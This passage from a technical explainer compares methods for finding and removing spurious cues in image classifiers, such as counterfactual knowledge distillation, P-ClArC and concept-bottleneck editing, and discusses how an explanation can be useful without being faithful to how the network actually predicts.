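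Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters an image until the network's prediction flips. A teacher, either a person or a reliable model, then judges whether the class has really changed. For example, a network meant to recognise smiles may rely on a watermark instead. If the altered image has a new watermark but the same unsmiling mouth, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling", and CFKD adds the image to the training set with that label.

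The conditions were deliberately hard. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation combined, and in one version the cue matched the class in 98% of them. A network that used only the cue would be right on 98% of the validation images, but its accuracy would be only 50% if every combination of cue and class counted equally. Each rare combination had eight training images and two validation images, so its validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that having so few of these images made choosing settings and selecting the best model unreliable.

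They report that the explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and that CFKD improved generalisation most consistently, so concept vectors are not the strongest explanation-based option in this comparison. Every method except CFKD needs labels for the cue, and an automatic tool for finding these labels had trouble with complex cues and very small groups. CFKD needs an image generator and a teacher to judge every altered picture, and it is hard to extend to many classes.

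P-ClArC also removes a cue for all classes at once, although snow may be a misleading cue for "dog" and a legitimate one for "ski slope". In a PCBM, a user can delete the concept's weight for one class only. Delzer and Bender did not include PCBM editing, so its accuracy relative to these methods is unknown.

### Useful without being faithful, and the reverse

An explanation can reveal a planted fault even if much of its account of a prediction is wrong. In the animal experiments, an explanation passed if one of its top three concepts was the planted one. A list of "snow", "mirror" and "car" would have passed for dogs in snow, even if mirrors and cars had no effect on the network. A developer who read that list would collect photographs of dogs without snow and improve the classifier, but someone using it to understand why the network recognised a particular dog would wrongly conclude that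 mirrors and cars mattered too.

Editing a model can also work when its concepts are mislabeled. Suppose the ten concepts for "keyboard" include "whiskers" and "paw", with their names swapped. A user would remove both as irrelevant to keyboards, and the edited model would be the same as if the names had been correct. A useful edit can therefore be weak evidence that each concept's score is valid.

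A complete explanation may also be too long for anyone to use. The class score of a ResNet-18 is exactly the sum of 512 channel contributions and a constant, but nobody can read 512 numbers for every photograph, and most channels have no reliable name. Shortening the list can leave out most of the score. If five concepts contribute 0.5 each to a class score and 95 others contribute 0.05 each, the five largest make up 34% of the total. Listing all 100 would be faithful, but the Mechanical Turk participants missed 43% of the concepts present when they had only 32 to check.

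A user study could measure both properties by giving some participants the real explanation and others an equally plausible one with altered coefficients. All participants would then predict how the network's output changes when a researcher removes the bed from a photograph. If both groups did equally well, their success would come from what they already know about bedrooms.
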